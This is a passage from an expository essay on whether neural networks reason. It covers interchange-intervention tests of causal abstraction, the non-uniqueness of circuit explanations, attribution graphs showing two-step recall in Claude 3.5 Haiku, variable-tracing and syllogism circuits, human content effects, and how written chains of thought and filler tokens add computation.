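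Suppose we build a network with four hidden neurons. For digits $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the first two neurons compute $\max(0, a-b)$ and $\max(0, b-a)$. Both are 0 if the first two digits match, and otherwise one of them is 1. The other two neurons do the same for $c$ and $d$. The network outputs yes if the total of the first two neurons equals the total of the last two. To map the algorithm to the network, we read S as "match" when the first two neurons are equal and as "no match" when they differ.

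To test the mapping, we run the network on 1 0 0 0 and record the values of the first two neurons, which are 1 and 0. Then we run it on 1 1 0 0, but overwrite the first two neurons with the recorded values. The totals are now 1 and 0, so the network outputs "no", which is the wrong answer for 1 1 0 0. The algorithm predicts this mistake, because it would also output "no" if S were changed to "no match" while the last two digits matched.

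This is an interchange intervention. There are 16 possible inputs, so there are 256 ways to choose one run and another to copy from. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of these swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree:

$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2} \sum_{b,s \in X} [N(b,s) = A(b,s)]$

Here $X$ is the set of inputs, $N(b,s)$ is the network's answer to $b$ with the chosen neurons copied from its run on $s$, and $A(b,s)$ is the algorithm's answer to $b$ with S copied from $s$. The square bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Our mapping scores 1. If we mapped S to the first neuron alone, the network and the algorithm would agree on only 168 of the 256 swaps, a score of 0.66.

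The test can also rule out an algorithm. Someone could solve the puzzle by comparing the first digit with the third and the second with the fourth, and saying yes if the two comparisons agree. With only 0s and 1s, this always gives the same answer as the original method. But the inputs 1 1 0 0 and 0 0 0 0 both leave all four hidden neurons at 0, although the first digit matches the third only in the second input. The neurons therefore don't record that comparison, and the network can't be using it as an intermediate step.

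Geiger and colleagues state the general requirement as

$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm and $i$ is an intervention on the network. The function $\omega$ finds the matching intervention on the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. So we can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and run the algorithm, and we should end up in the same place.

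In a trained network, a step rarely has its own neurons. One neuron might hold $u + v$ and another $u - v$, where $u$ and $v$ are two different steps. Copying either neuron would disturb both steps, so the researcher has to work out $u$ and $v$, replace $u$, and convert back to neuron values. In earlier work on a network trained on the pairs puzzle, Geiger and his co-workers couldn't match the algorithm to groups of neurons, but they could match it to the network after rotating the space of activations, a slightly more general version of the same trick.

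Researchers usually find the rotation by gradient descent, adjusting it until the swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts. Training the map to pass the test is reasonable as long as the map is too simple to carry out the algorithm on its own.

### Searching a whole network

Interpretability researchers usually write about "the" circuit for a task, as if there were only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, or "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

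They first ran every possible part of the network on its own, deleting the rest, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could carry out their steps. Both algorithms fitted the network with a perfect interchange score. Together they had 159 such mappings, not counting those contained in larger ones. In a fuller search on a network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues tried 56 logical formulas for XOR, and four passed.

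When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Two of the four formulas that passed are "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", and the mappings that Méloux and colleagues list for them use the same neurons. One neuron encodes whether both inputs are true and another whether at least one is. The formulas differ only in whether a given value is taken to mean "both" or "not both". The other two formulas repeat a check already made. Some real ambiguity remains, because either of two neurons can represent "at least one".

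Some of the circuit readings would also fail a stricter test. For example, one circuit can be read as outputting true when neuron P is false, or as outputting true when P is false and neuron Q is true. Q is true whenever P is false, so the two readings agree on every input. But if an experimenter copied a false Q from one run into another where P is false, the readings would predict different outputs. The circuit-first search didn't include such swaps. The algorithm-first search did, and it still found more than one answer.

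It is hard to know how much of this carries over to language models. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. A language model has to use its neurons for many tasks, which might leave less room for alternative explanations. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. They think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why it would.

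### When the map does the work

Méloux and colleagues used simple maps, which read a logical value directly from a neuron or a group of neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed any map, however complicated, provided it is reversible. They proved that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task.

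The first assumption is that the possible inputs can be listed, as finite strings of text can. Second, no layer may lose any information about the input. Third, for every layer and every possible answer, some state of the layer must lead to that answer. Fourth, the network needs a neuron for each step of the algorithm, in the right order, with at least one to spare in every layer. Finally, the network has to get every answer right.

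Sutter and colleagues argue that these are reasonable assumptions for language models. For example, they show that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second one, if we ignore rounding. Our hand-built network for the pairs puzzle doesn't satisfy it, because its hidden neurons take the same values on 1 1 0 0 as on 0 0 0 0. That is why we could rule out the rival algorithm there.

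The proof relies, roughly, on the fact that each layer still contains all the information about the input. The map can therefore recover the input, compute the value of the algorithm's variable and store it in a slot of its own. When the experimenter changes that slot, the reverse map produces a state of the layer that makes the rest of the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The map is a bit like a codebook so elaborate that it can decode any novel into any other of the same length, in which case the second novel comes from the codebook.

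Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using small neural networks. In one task, they had Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters complete sentences like the earlier one about John, Mary and the bottle. The algorithm they tested has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With these maps, the algorithm reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on untrained models with random weights.

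The theorem doesn't predict this result, because it assumes that the network solves the task, and untrained networks don't. The result is therefore separate evidence that a powerful map can supply an algorithm the network lacks. On the pairs puzzle, the most complex maps scored over 80 per cent on untrained networks.

But the maps didn't always work. An algorithm that copies the first object and then works out the answer in a single step never got much above 50 per cent, even with a non-linear map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map being too small. More importantly, when they trained a map for the sentence task on one set of names and tested it on different names, it scored low.

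### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam had already raised a version of this problem in 1988, when he argued that every ordinary physical system that interacts with its surroundings implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B in four seconds. A rock warming in the sun is in a slightly different physical state each second, and we can call these states 1, 2, 3 and 4. If we define A as "1 or 3" and B as "2 or 4", the rock also goes through A, B, A, B. If implementing the right automaton were enough to have a mind, the rock would have a mind.

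Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that implementing an automaton takes much more than this. A real automaton would have gone through different states if it had received a different input, and Putnam's definitions don't specify what the rock would have done. For automata whose states have several components, Geiger and colleagues explain, Chalmers also required each component to correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the parts to affect one another as the components do.

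Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answered with the weaker claim that, over a limited period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a particular program. The trace is the series of states the automaton actually goes through. Even if Bishop is right, a trace is of little use for predicting what a network would do with a different input.

Chalmers's reply still works against the rock, but it is less effective against the new results. An algorithm that passes Sutter and colleagues' test has the right counterfactuals, because the network gives the predicted answer after every permitted swap. Geiger and colleagues therefore describe the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. But the theorem is narrower than Putnam's argument in one way, because it covers only networks that solve the task and have enough room for the algorithm, so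 it doesn't apply to a rock.

Someone who agrees with Chalmers could object that the slots in such a map aren't parts of the network. But if only neurons or groups of neurons count as parts, the network Geiger studied didn't implement the algorithm for the pairs puzzle either, since he had to rotate its activations first. To accept the rotation and reject the elaborate map, we need a further rule about which maps are acceptable, and the demand for counterfactuals doesn't provide one. That demand also doesn't imply that a network implements only one algorithm, so it doesn't conflict with Méloux and colleagues' results.

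Geiger and colleagues give an example of how odd an acceptable map can be. In a version based on the pairs puzzle, a pupil knows the answer to every set of four objects by heart. She also notes whether the first two match, but never uses the note. The last two match exactly when her note agrees with her answer, so we can define a state that records whether they match. If we allow suitably complicated interventions, she implements the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results. Most people would say that she doesn't use this algorithm. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that she implements it, but they deny that this makes it a good explanation of what she does.

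### Ways of narrowing the choice

One remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. There is some reason to expect networks to store information linearly, because the next layer can then use it easily. The restriction also fits some of Sutter and colleagues' results. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the score with a linear map rose during training roughly as the model learned the sentence task, while an eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly 100 per cent from the start. But the linear map sometimes did better than the model itself, which suggests that the map had learned some of the task too.

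Networks may also store some things non-linearly. Small recurrent networks do, although Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which a variable of this kind had been shown to be non-linear. A linear map would miss any such variable. And banning complicated maps wouldn't have helped Méloux and colleagues, whose maps were already simple.

We could also prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this would leave just one, and they ask whether we should reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron. Simplicity is more useful for judging maps. If we count the map's complexity as part of the explanation, an algorithm that we need an eight-layer network to find in an untrained model no longer seems simple. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had a similar argument about classifiers trained on activations,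 and never agreed on how to trade accuracy against complexity.

Testing on new inputs seems the most promising remedy. Sutter and colleagues' map failed on new names, which shows that it didn't capture a general way in which the model keeps track of names. The two methods for the pairs puzzle also give different answers on some new inputs. Given a circle, a square and two stars, someone who compares neighbours will say no, because only the second pair matches. Someone who compares the first object with the third and the second with the fourth will find two mismatches and say yes. Geiger and colleagues also cite Huang and others, who used linear maps to find variables in models and could then predict how the models would handle variants of a task, such as a question about a price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

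However, this only helps if the explanations disagree on some new inputs. XOR has just four possible inputs, and every formula for it is right on all of them. A map can also generalise well to one kind of new input and badly to another, so the result depends on which inputs the researcher thinks of trying. Sutter and colleagues' maps, for example, did well on new sentences when the names were familiar.

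We could also accept that several explanations are correct. Williams and colleagues recommend judging descriptions of a network by how well they help us understand, predict and change it, and they expect different descriptions to suit different purposes. This works well for descriptions at different levels of detail, but it is less satisfying for XOR, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the purpose and the kind of description fixed. They compare the situation to classical mechanics, where physicists work comfortably with two formulations that make the same predictions but posit different underlying entities.

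Ayonrinde and Jaburi would not accept that, since they hold that there is one ideal explanation, which must match the network's intermediate states. But comparing an algorithm's variables with a layer of activations again requires a map from one to the other. Unless they say which maps are allowed, an algorithm can be made to match by using an elaborate map.

### Whether there is still a mechanism

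Every swap still has a definite outcome, so none of these results suggest that a network has no mechanism. The two XOR formulas that share their neurons also predict the same effect from changing one of those neurons, so an engineer could use either to repair the network.

It is harder to say when two networks have the same mechanism. If we allow any map, every network that meets Sutter and colleagues' assumptions runs every algorithm for its task that it has room for. Saying that a network runs one of them would tell us little more than that it gets the answers right. A definition of reasoning based on mechanism would then hardly differ from the purely behavioural one that Block rejected, and a network that had memorised its answers could count as having worked them out.

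With simpler maps, we can again find differences between networks. Our network for the pairs puzzle compares neighbouring digits, and someone could build another that compares the first with the third. Both would give the same answers, but we could tell them apart with swaps. So the mechanism-based notion doesn't have to assume that each network has exactly one algorithm to find, as long as it limits the maps. Choosing that limit is partly a judgement about what makes a good explanation, and researchers who choose differently may disagree about whether two networks reason in the same way.

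A high interchange score is only part of the evidence needed to show that a language model reaches a conclusion through a certain intermediate step. We would also want to know how complicated the researcher's map was, whether it works on an untrained copy of the model, and which other algorithms she tried to fit to the same activations. If she tried none, we can't tell whether the score supports her algorithm over others.

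## Two-step recall and syllogisms, circuits that resemble inferences

The capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. A person could have memorized this or worked it out from the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, and the answer alone wouldn't show which. Researchers at Anthropic looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku to see how it gets from Dallas to Austin, and their experiment is some of the best evidence that a language model can reach an answer through an intermediate conclusion. Other groups have looked for mechanisms closer to logic in a network that traces variables through computer programs and in small language models that complete syllogisms.

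### How researchers draw an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Besides attention, the layers of a transformer contain neurons that process each token's vector separately. These neurons are hard to interpret because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a substitute, called a transcoder, to imitate the neurons' output with a much larger set of artificial neurons, called features. The training penalises both inaccurate imitation and having many features active at once. In the transcoder for Haiku, only about a hundred of the 30 million features are active at any one token. To name a feature, a researcher reads passages that activate it and looks for what they have in common.

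Replacing the neurons with the transcoder gives a copy of the model that is easier to read but not very accurate. On a small 18-layer model, the best copy picked the same next token as the original for half of the prompts. The test left out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80 per cent confidence. So the researchers repair the copy for each prompt they study. They add back the difference between the copy's activations and the original's as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and hold attention fixed at the pattern the original used on that prompt. The repaired copy then gives exactly the same output as the original.

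In the repaired copy, the total input to a feature $t$ is a simple sum:

$h_t = \sum_s a_s w_{s \to t}$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier node $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. If a Texas feature has activation 3 and its connection to an Austin feature has strength 0.5, it contributes 1.5. If a feature for capitals contributes another 0.8, the total is 2.3, and the Austin feature becomes active if that exceeds its threshold.

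An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions. Even a short prompt can have millions of them, so the researchers remove the nodes and connections that matter least to the answer. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes remain, and the researchers group similar ones by hand.

The repaired copy is built to give the right output, so its output is not evidence that it works like the original model. To test this, the researchers change the activity in the original model that corresponds to a group of features and check whether the effects match the graph.

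### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. Both the Texas features and the capital-naming features then promote "Austin".

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features became less active, but the capital-naming features hardly changed. The model then named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-naming features instead, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital.

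They also replaced the intermediate step. They ran a similar prompt about Oakland, which is in California, and noted which features were active for California. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", California's capital. Other replacements worked too, although replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state sometimes took a stronger intervention.

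The swap resembles the interchange interventions used to test for causal abstraction, but avoids one of their problems. The researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels until the swap worked.

But the graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas. Haiku seems to have a two-step route and a shortcut, and on this prompt both lead to the same answer. A juror may be in a similar position if she has good evidence against a defendant and also dislikes him, and either would be enough for her to convict. The swap shows that the Texas step can determine the answer, since the model answered "Sacramento" although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. It is weaker evidence of how much each route contributes without intervention. The researchers suppress a feature by pushing it below zero, which is a stronger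 change than switching it off.

### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from the successes. They present the Dallas case as proof that such a mechanism exists in this model, without claiming it is typical. A graph that shows no intermediate step for another prompt is only weak evidence that the model didn't take one.

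Error nodes are one reason. The graph can show that an error node affected the answer, but nothing leads into the node, so researchers can't trace where its contribution came from and could miss an important step.

Attention may be a bigger gap for anyone looking for inferences. The researchers copy the attention pattern from the original model, so the graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved. The Dallas prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a model that used the prompt's grammar would have to work out which words go together. Much of that work may happen in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

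### Retrieving facts and following rules

Even if Haiku takes both steps, each step might only retrieve a memorised fact. In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea distinguishes two kinds of computation. In a content-specific computation, a step is correct because of what its particular inputs and outputs are about. Millière and Buckner give the example of a language model that has learned to put "cat" after "Curiosity killed the". A content-independent computation (Shea calls it non-content-specific) applies the same procedure to any content, as modus ponens does.

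The step from Dallas to Texas looks content-specific. Nothing about the word "Dallas" implies Texas, so the model must have stored the connection. The next step, from Texas to its capital, could also be content-specific if the model has a separate association for each state and its capital, or the model could have a general way to look up whatever property the prompt asks for. The California swap doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because the model had also learned the capital of California.

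A prompt with invented facts would be a better test. Suppose it says that Dallas has joined a new state called Zembla, whose capital is Quill. If the model answered "Quill" and the researchers found an intermediate Zembla step, the model would have had to use the premises in the prompt, because stored facts about American geography couldn't explain the result.

### A network that traces variables

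Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, chose a task in which stored facts are useless. They trained a transformer from scratch on 450,000 short programs. Each program has sixteen lines that give a value to a letter, followed by a question about one of the letters. A shortened version might be:

m = 4

t = 7

a = m

k = t

r = a

The correct answer for r is 4, because r equals a, a equals m, and m equals 4. The lines about t and k are distractors. In the next program r might be 9, so memorising its value wouldn't help. Questions need between one and four steps. The trained network answered more than 99.9 per cent of new programs correctly.

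If we read "=" as equality, the network is drawing conclusions that the premises entail. The principle is close to what Achilles wrote down as his first premise, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. The program has no line for this principle, and if the network has it at all, it has it as a way of processing the lines.

To find the mechanism, Wu and colleagues used interchange interventions. They changed the number at the start of the chain, say from 4 to 9, and copied the resulting activations at one token and layer into a run on the original program. If the network then output 9, those activations carried the value. In many programs, the value moved along the chain in later and later layers, from the 4 in "m = 4" to the m in "a = m", then to the a in "r = a", and finally to the question. One attention head helped with both the second and third steps, which suggests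 that the network reuses an operation instead of having a separate one for each step.

Wu and colleagues also found that the network keeps digits and letters in different parts of its activations. They could swap one without changing the other, and the swaps succeeded 92 per cent of the time for digits and 87 per cent for letters.

This is good evidence for a content-independent computation, at least in a setting with only 26 letters and ten digits. Millière and Buckner call it a clear case. But in programs that need four steps, Wu and colleagues could trace the signal only through the second step, even though the network still answered correctly.

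### A shortcut that never went away

The network learned simpler strategies before this one. During the first 800 updates of its weights, it learned only to answer with a digit, and it was right about 12 per cent of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent because it had learned to give the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This often works because long chains tend to start near the top of the program. The network learned to follow the chain only much later, and its accuracy rose above 99 per cent.

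The first-line shortcut survived training here, unlike the memorised answers in the modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied, which disappeared as the general method took over. Even the finished network passed a number on the first line straight to the final token at one of the earliest layers, before tracing the chain. Wu and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism overrides the shortcut only when the shortcut would give the wrong answer.

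When the answer really is on the first line, it is unclear whether the network inferred it. The direct cause seems to be a guess that happens to be right. But if the network would have corrected a wrong guess, its answer still depends on the chain in a way that a lucky guess doesn't. Similarly, a man who guesses that his keys are in his coat and then checks knows where they are. The comparison holds only if the general mechanism also does some checking in these programs. Wu and colleagues' interventions show that the shortcut produces the number, but they don't establish that anything confirms it.

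### A circuit for syllogisms

The programs are artificial, and the network never learned English. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) looked for something similar in GPT-2 Medium, a small model trained on ordinary text. They gave it prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and counted the model as successful if it gave C a higher probability than B.

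They found that several attention heads initially raise the score of B, because the conclusion starts like the first premise, "All A are B", and the model tends to repeat what followed those words before. Other heads detect that B occurs in both premises. A head in the middle of the network uses this information to lower the score of B. Later heads carry the result to the final token, and C ends up with a higher score than B.

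Kim and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the activity of attention heads with its average. C lost its lead over B when they did this to the heads in the circuit, but kept it when they did this to all the other heads instead. The circuit is content-independent to the extent that it also worked with numbers in place of letters and with "Each A is B" in place of "All A are B".

It is less clear that this is a circuit for logic. It stops the model from concluding "all A are B", which is valid but pointless because it repeats a premise. Kim and colleagues describe B as the wrong conclusion and the circuit as a form of error correction, but "all A are B" follows from the premises as surely as "all A are C" does.

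Like the circuit for John, Mary and the bottle, this one suppresses a repeated term, so Chan and colleagues' worry about that circuit applies here too. The model might answer C even where C doesn't follow. Kim and colleagues tried fifteen forms of syllogism, all valid, so the results don't show whether the circuit can tell a valid form from an invalid one.

Across the fifteen forms, the model showed no general grasp of syllogisms. It scored above 60 per cent on only four, all without negation, and for those four the circuit was both necessary and sufficient. On the form "All C are B. No A are B. Therefore, no A are", it preferred the correct answer, C, only 4 per cent of the time. Otherwise it preferred B, which again repeats a premise.

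Kim and colleagues found compatible patterns in larger models from the Pythia and Llama families. Two Qwen models suppressed the middle term at a different point in the text and correctly completed nearly every syllogism that used letters as terms. All of these models have at most 1.5 billion parameters, so they are only a rough guide to how today's much larger leading models handle the same prompts.

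### Pilots and blond people

The circuit is less reliable when the terms are words. Kim and colleagues used true premises, such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal", and false ones, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond". In both cases, disabling the circuit made the model less likely to give the valid new conclusion, but the circuit was enough on its own only when the premises were true.

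They conclude that the model's knowledge of the world, held in other attention heads, contaminates the circuit. This explanation doesn't quite fit the experiment, which switched off the attention heads outside the circuit, so they couldn't interfere. If performance still didn't recover, the model may have needed some of those heads to reach a conclusion as odd as "all pilots are blond". Or the interference may come from the neurons between the attention layers, which the test left running.

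Another of their experiments supports the conclusion more directly. In "All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are", the word "pilots" shouldn't affect the choice between "blond" and "people". So they replaced the first term in the first premise and the conclusion, and left everything else unchanged. When the terms were letters, the model's preference for the valid new conclusion stayed the same on average. When they were words, it fell by 0.66 on the model's internal scale, although the effect varied a lot between examples.

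### Content effects in people

People also find it hard to ignore what an argument is about, which psychologists call a content effect. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) compares two arguments. One says that all students read and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. The other says that all students read and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors. Both have the same invalid form, but people often accept the first and much less often accept the second. In an experiment by Evans and others, people accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions about 90 per cent of the time.

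Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems and gave them to people and to several language models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of PaLM 2. On very easy problems, such as working out what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, people and models did well whether or not the answer was believable. On syllogisms, believable conclusions misled both groups, and the problems people got wrong tended to be hard for the models too.

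They also used the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over D and 7, since a D behind the 7 would break it. Most people choose D, but far more choose 3 than 7. In an earlier study, even mathematicians got this abstract version right less than half the time. If the cards stand for drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, many more people correctly check the person with a beer and the sixteen-year-old. Several of the models also did significantly better with realistic rules.

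These models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The comparison still supports Cappelen and Dever's reply that people also fall short of ideal rationality. But similar errors don't prove that the mechanisms are similar, because a model that learned from human writing could reproduce human mistakes without sharing whatever produces them in people.

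### Whether 798 is even

Most adults can explain that a number is even if it ends in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) cites Lupyan's earlier finding that people are nonetheless slow to recognize 798 as even and often call it odd. Many of those who get it right also say that 798 is "less even" than 400. The odd first two digits of 798 apparently influence these judgments, though they shouldn't.

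Cognitive scientists would describe this with the distinction between competence and performance. Competence is what a system can do given its knowledge or mechanisms, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. A tired accountant may add a column wrongly but still know how to add, while a pupil who doesn't know how may get a sum right by copying her neighbour. On this view, someone who calls 798 odd knows the rule, but something else interfered with applying it.

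Studdiford and Lupyan suggest instead that people solve such problems by matching the whole situation to familiar patterns, so irrelevant details affect the answer. They asked 142 people and 46 language models about everyday events. In one item, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The intended answer is colder. Both people and models often got this wrong, but they did well when the soup was on the stove. In a second experiment, people often repeated their mistakes when they saw the same question again, so the mistakes weren't just lapses of attention.

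The researchers then found neurons in the models that respond to the particular content of a scenario and others that respond to its abstract structure. When they disturbed the neurons' activity, the content-sensitive ones mattered more for how closely a model's answers resembled people's.

This doesn't show that the abstract neurons do nothing. A model can be more accurate without answering more like people. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, the two most accurate models the paper highlights, did better than the participants but matched their answers less closely. The inference from models to people is also indirect, because nobody changed anything in a human brain. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that inconsistent answers alone can't show whether a system lacks an abstract competence or has it but fails to express it.

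### Rules that often lose

A claim of competence needs evidence besides the right answers, because otherwise someone could defend any rule by calling every exception a performance error. For example, they could say that GPT-2 has completely mastered syllogisms but that something always interferes when there is a negation.

We can check whether the rule still influences the model when it doesn't determine the answer. When Kim and colleagues disabled their circuit, performance fell even on syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, so the circuit was contributing to those answers whether or not it determined them.

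Removing the interference can help show whether a rule was there all along. Someone who called 798 odd will presumably see that 8 is even once she covers the first two digits, which is a good reason to say she had the rule. Likewise, a circuit isolated from the rest of its network should do better if the rest was only interfering with it. Kim and colleagues' circuit didn't recover on false premises, so the case for a hidden competence is weaker there. In Wu and colleagues' network, the rule usually overrides the shortcut.

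People also treat some of their answers as mistakes. Once the woman has looked at the last digit, she will take back her answer because of the rule. Her corrections help with Kripke's question about which rule she was following, since they favour "ends in an even digit" over "looks even". GPT-2 can't correct its answer when it completes a syllogism in a single forward pass. A model that checks its own work might provide this kind of evidence, but we would need to know that the rule caused the correction.

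So a system can have a rule even if other processes often override it, as long as the rule still has some effect when overridden and determines the answer when the interference is gone. How often the system follows the rule matters less. By that standard, people have the rule for even numbers. GPT-2 has something that pushes it towards the valid new conclusion, but the rule may only be to avoid repeating the middle term.

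### Which of these are inferences

Boghossian's taking condition is the hardest to apply. None of these experiments tested whether the model takes its premises to support its conclusion, so we don't know whether Haiku or GPT-2 meets it. The variable-tracing network almost certainly doesn't, since it is hard to see how a network that handles only letters and digits could have any attitude to its premises. Boghossian meant the condition for conscious reasoning by a person, so this failure wouldn't surprise him.

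Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require states with sentence-like parts and a built-in rule that responds to how those parts are arranged. Wu and colleagues' network comes closest to meeting these requirements. It applies the same procedure to different letters and digits, and researchers can swap a letter without disturbing the digit, which is some evidence that its states have parts. Millière and Buckner still leave open whether the network meets the requirements, because nobody has shown that the parts fit together like the parts of a sentence, or that the procedure is as robust as a built-in rule should be.

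The Dallas circuit doesn't meet this standard on present evidence. A stored link from Dallas to Texas is like a routine that goes straight from rain to wet streets, which Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum don't count as inference. No one has tested whether the second step uses a general procedure, or whether the features for Texas and "capital" combine in a structured way or simply add up.

The syllogism circuit has a procedure that works for different letters, but Millière and Buckner take the account to require a logical rule, one that leads from true premises to true conclusions. "Avoid the repeated term" isn't such a rule. If the account also allows bad rules, as Gottlieb and colleagues think, the circuit might qualify if it responds to the order of the terms as well as the repetition, which the fifteen valid forms don't test.

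Buckner's account has weaker requirements. An inference must draw on general similarities and be more than a memorised response, but it needn't follow a logical rule or use sentence-like states. Wu and colleagues' general mechanism easily meets these requirements, and Haiku's second step plausibly does too. One set of features for naming capitals works with several states, and replacing the state with something less like a US state sometimes takes a stronger intervention, as one would expect if similarity matters.

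The syllogism circuit probably also meets this lower standard, since it handles new letters and some changes of wording. If it also outputs C when the premises don't support C, it processes a bad argument like a good one because the two look alike. Buckner could count that as a bad inference, like the lioness's on the thin sand.

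## Written chains of thought, stated reasons and actual causes

The circuits for Dallas and for syllogisms produce an answer in a single forward pass, but today's most advanced models often write for pages before they answer. This text might be the model's reasoning, a report of reasoning that happens elsewhere, or something that helps the model without describing anything. Many researchers treat it as a report. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model.

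An explanation that a model gives after its answer can't have helped produce that answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, first added 36 and 59 and only then described carrying the 1. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) points out that asking for an explanation runs the model again, and that the result is an output like any other. The second run could describe the first correctly, but nothing in the process guarantees that it will. A chain of thought could affect the answer because it comes first.

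### Why it helps to write things down

Suppose someone hides a ball under the second of five cups and then swaps the cups two at a time. Swapping the cups in positions 2 and 5 moves the ball to position 5. Swapping 1 and 3 leaves it there, and swapping 5 and 4 moves it to position 4. Each step depends on the result of the one before.

A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps, however long the list of swaps is. Merrill and Sabharwal made this precise in 2023. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman explain in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve if its width can grow, within limits, with the length of the problem. Most computer scientists believe that following the ball through any number of swaps is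 not in this class, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, a model that has to answer immediately will fail when the list is long enough.

Writing out the steps removes this limit. If the model writes "now 5, still 5, now 4", each later pass can read the ball's last position and only has to work out one more swap. The text is then part of the computation, like the figures people write down when they multiply on paper. If we changed the first "now 5" to "now 3", a model that works this way would follow the ball to position 1 instead of 4.

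### Computing with dots

Some of the benefit may come from having extra tokens, whatever they are. Pfau and colleagues tested this with a puzzle. A model gets a list of pairs of digits, such as 01, 10, 73 and 27, and has to say whether any three of them add up to 00 when it adds each column separately and keeps only the last digit of each sum. Here 10, 73 and 27 do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both make 10.

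They trained a tiny transformer, with 34 million parameters and four layers, on this puzzle alone. On long lists it failed when it had to answer immediately, but it got every answer right when a row of dots came between the puzzle and the answer. The dots contain no information about the puzzle, but the model computes new activations at each one. It can add the first two entries at one dot, another two at the next, and so on. In a later layer, it can search at each dot for a third entry that completes that dot's sum.

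The model can compute all these sums in parallel. Dots wouldn't solve the problem of the cups, where each step needs the previous result, because a model with dots is still limited to TC⁰. The small model learned to use dots only when its training included written solutions that split the puzzle into independent sums. More natural solutions, in which later steps depend on earlier ones, weren't enough. At the time, commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on ordinary benchmarks when given filler text.

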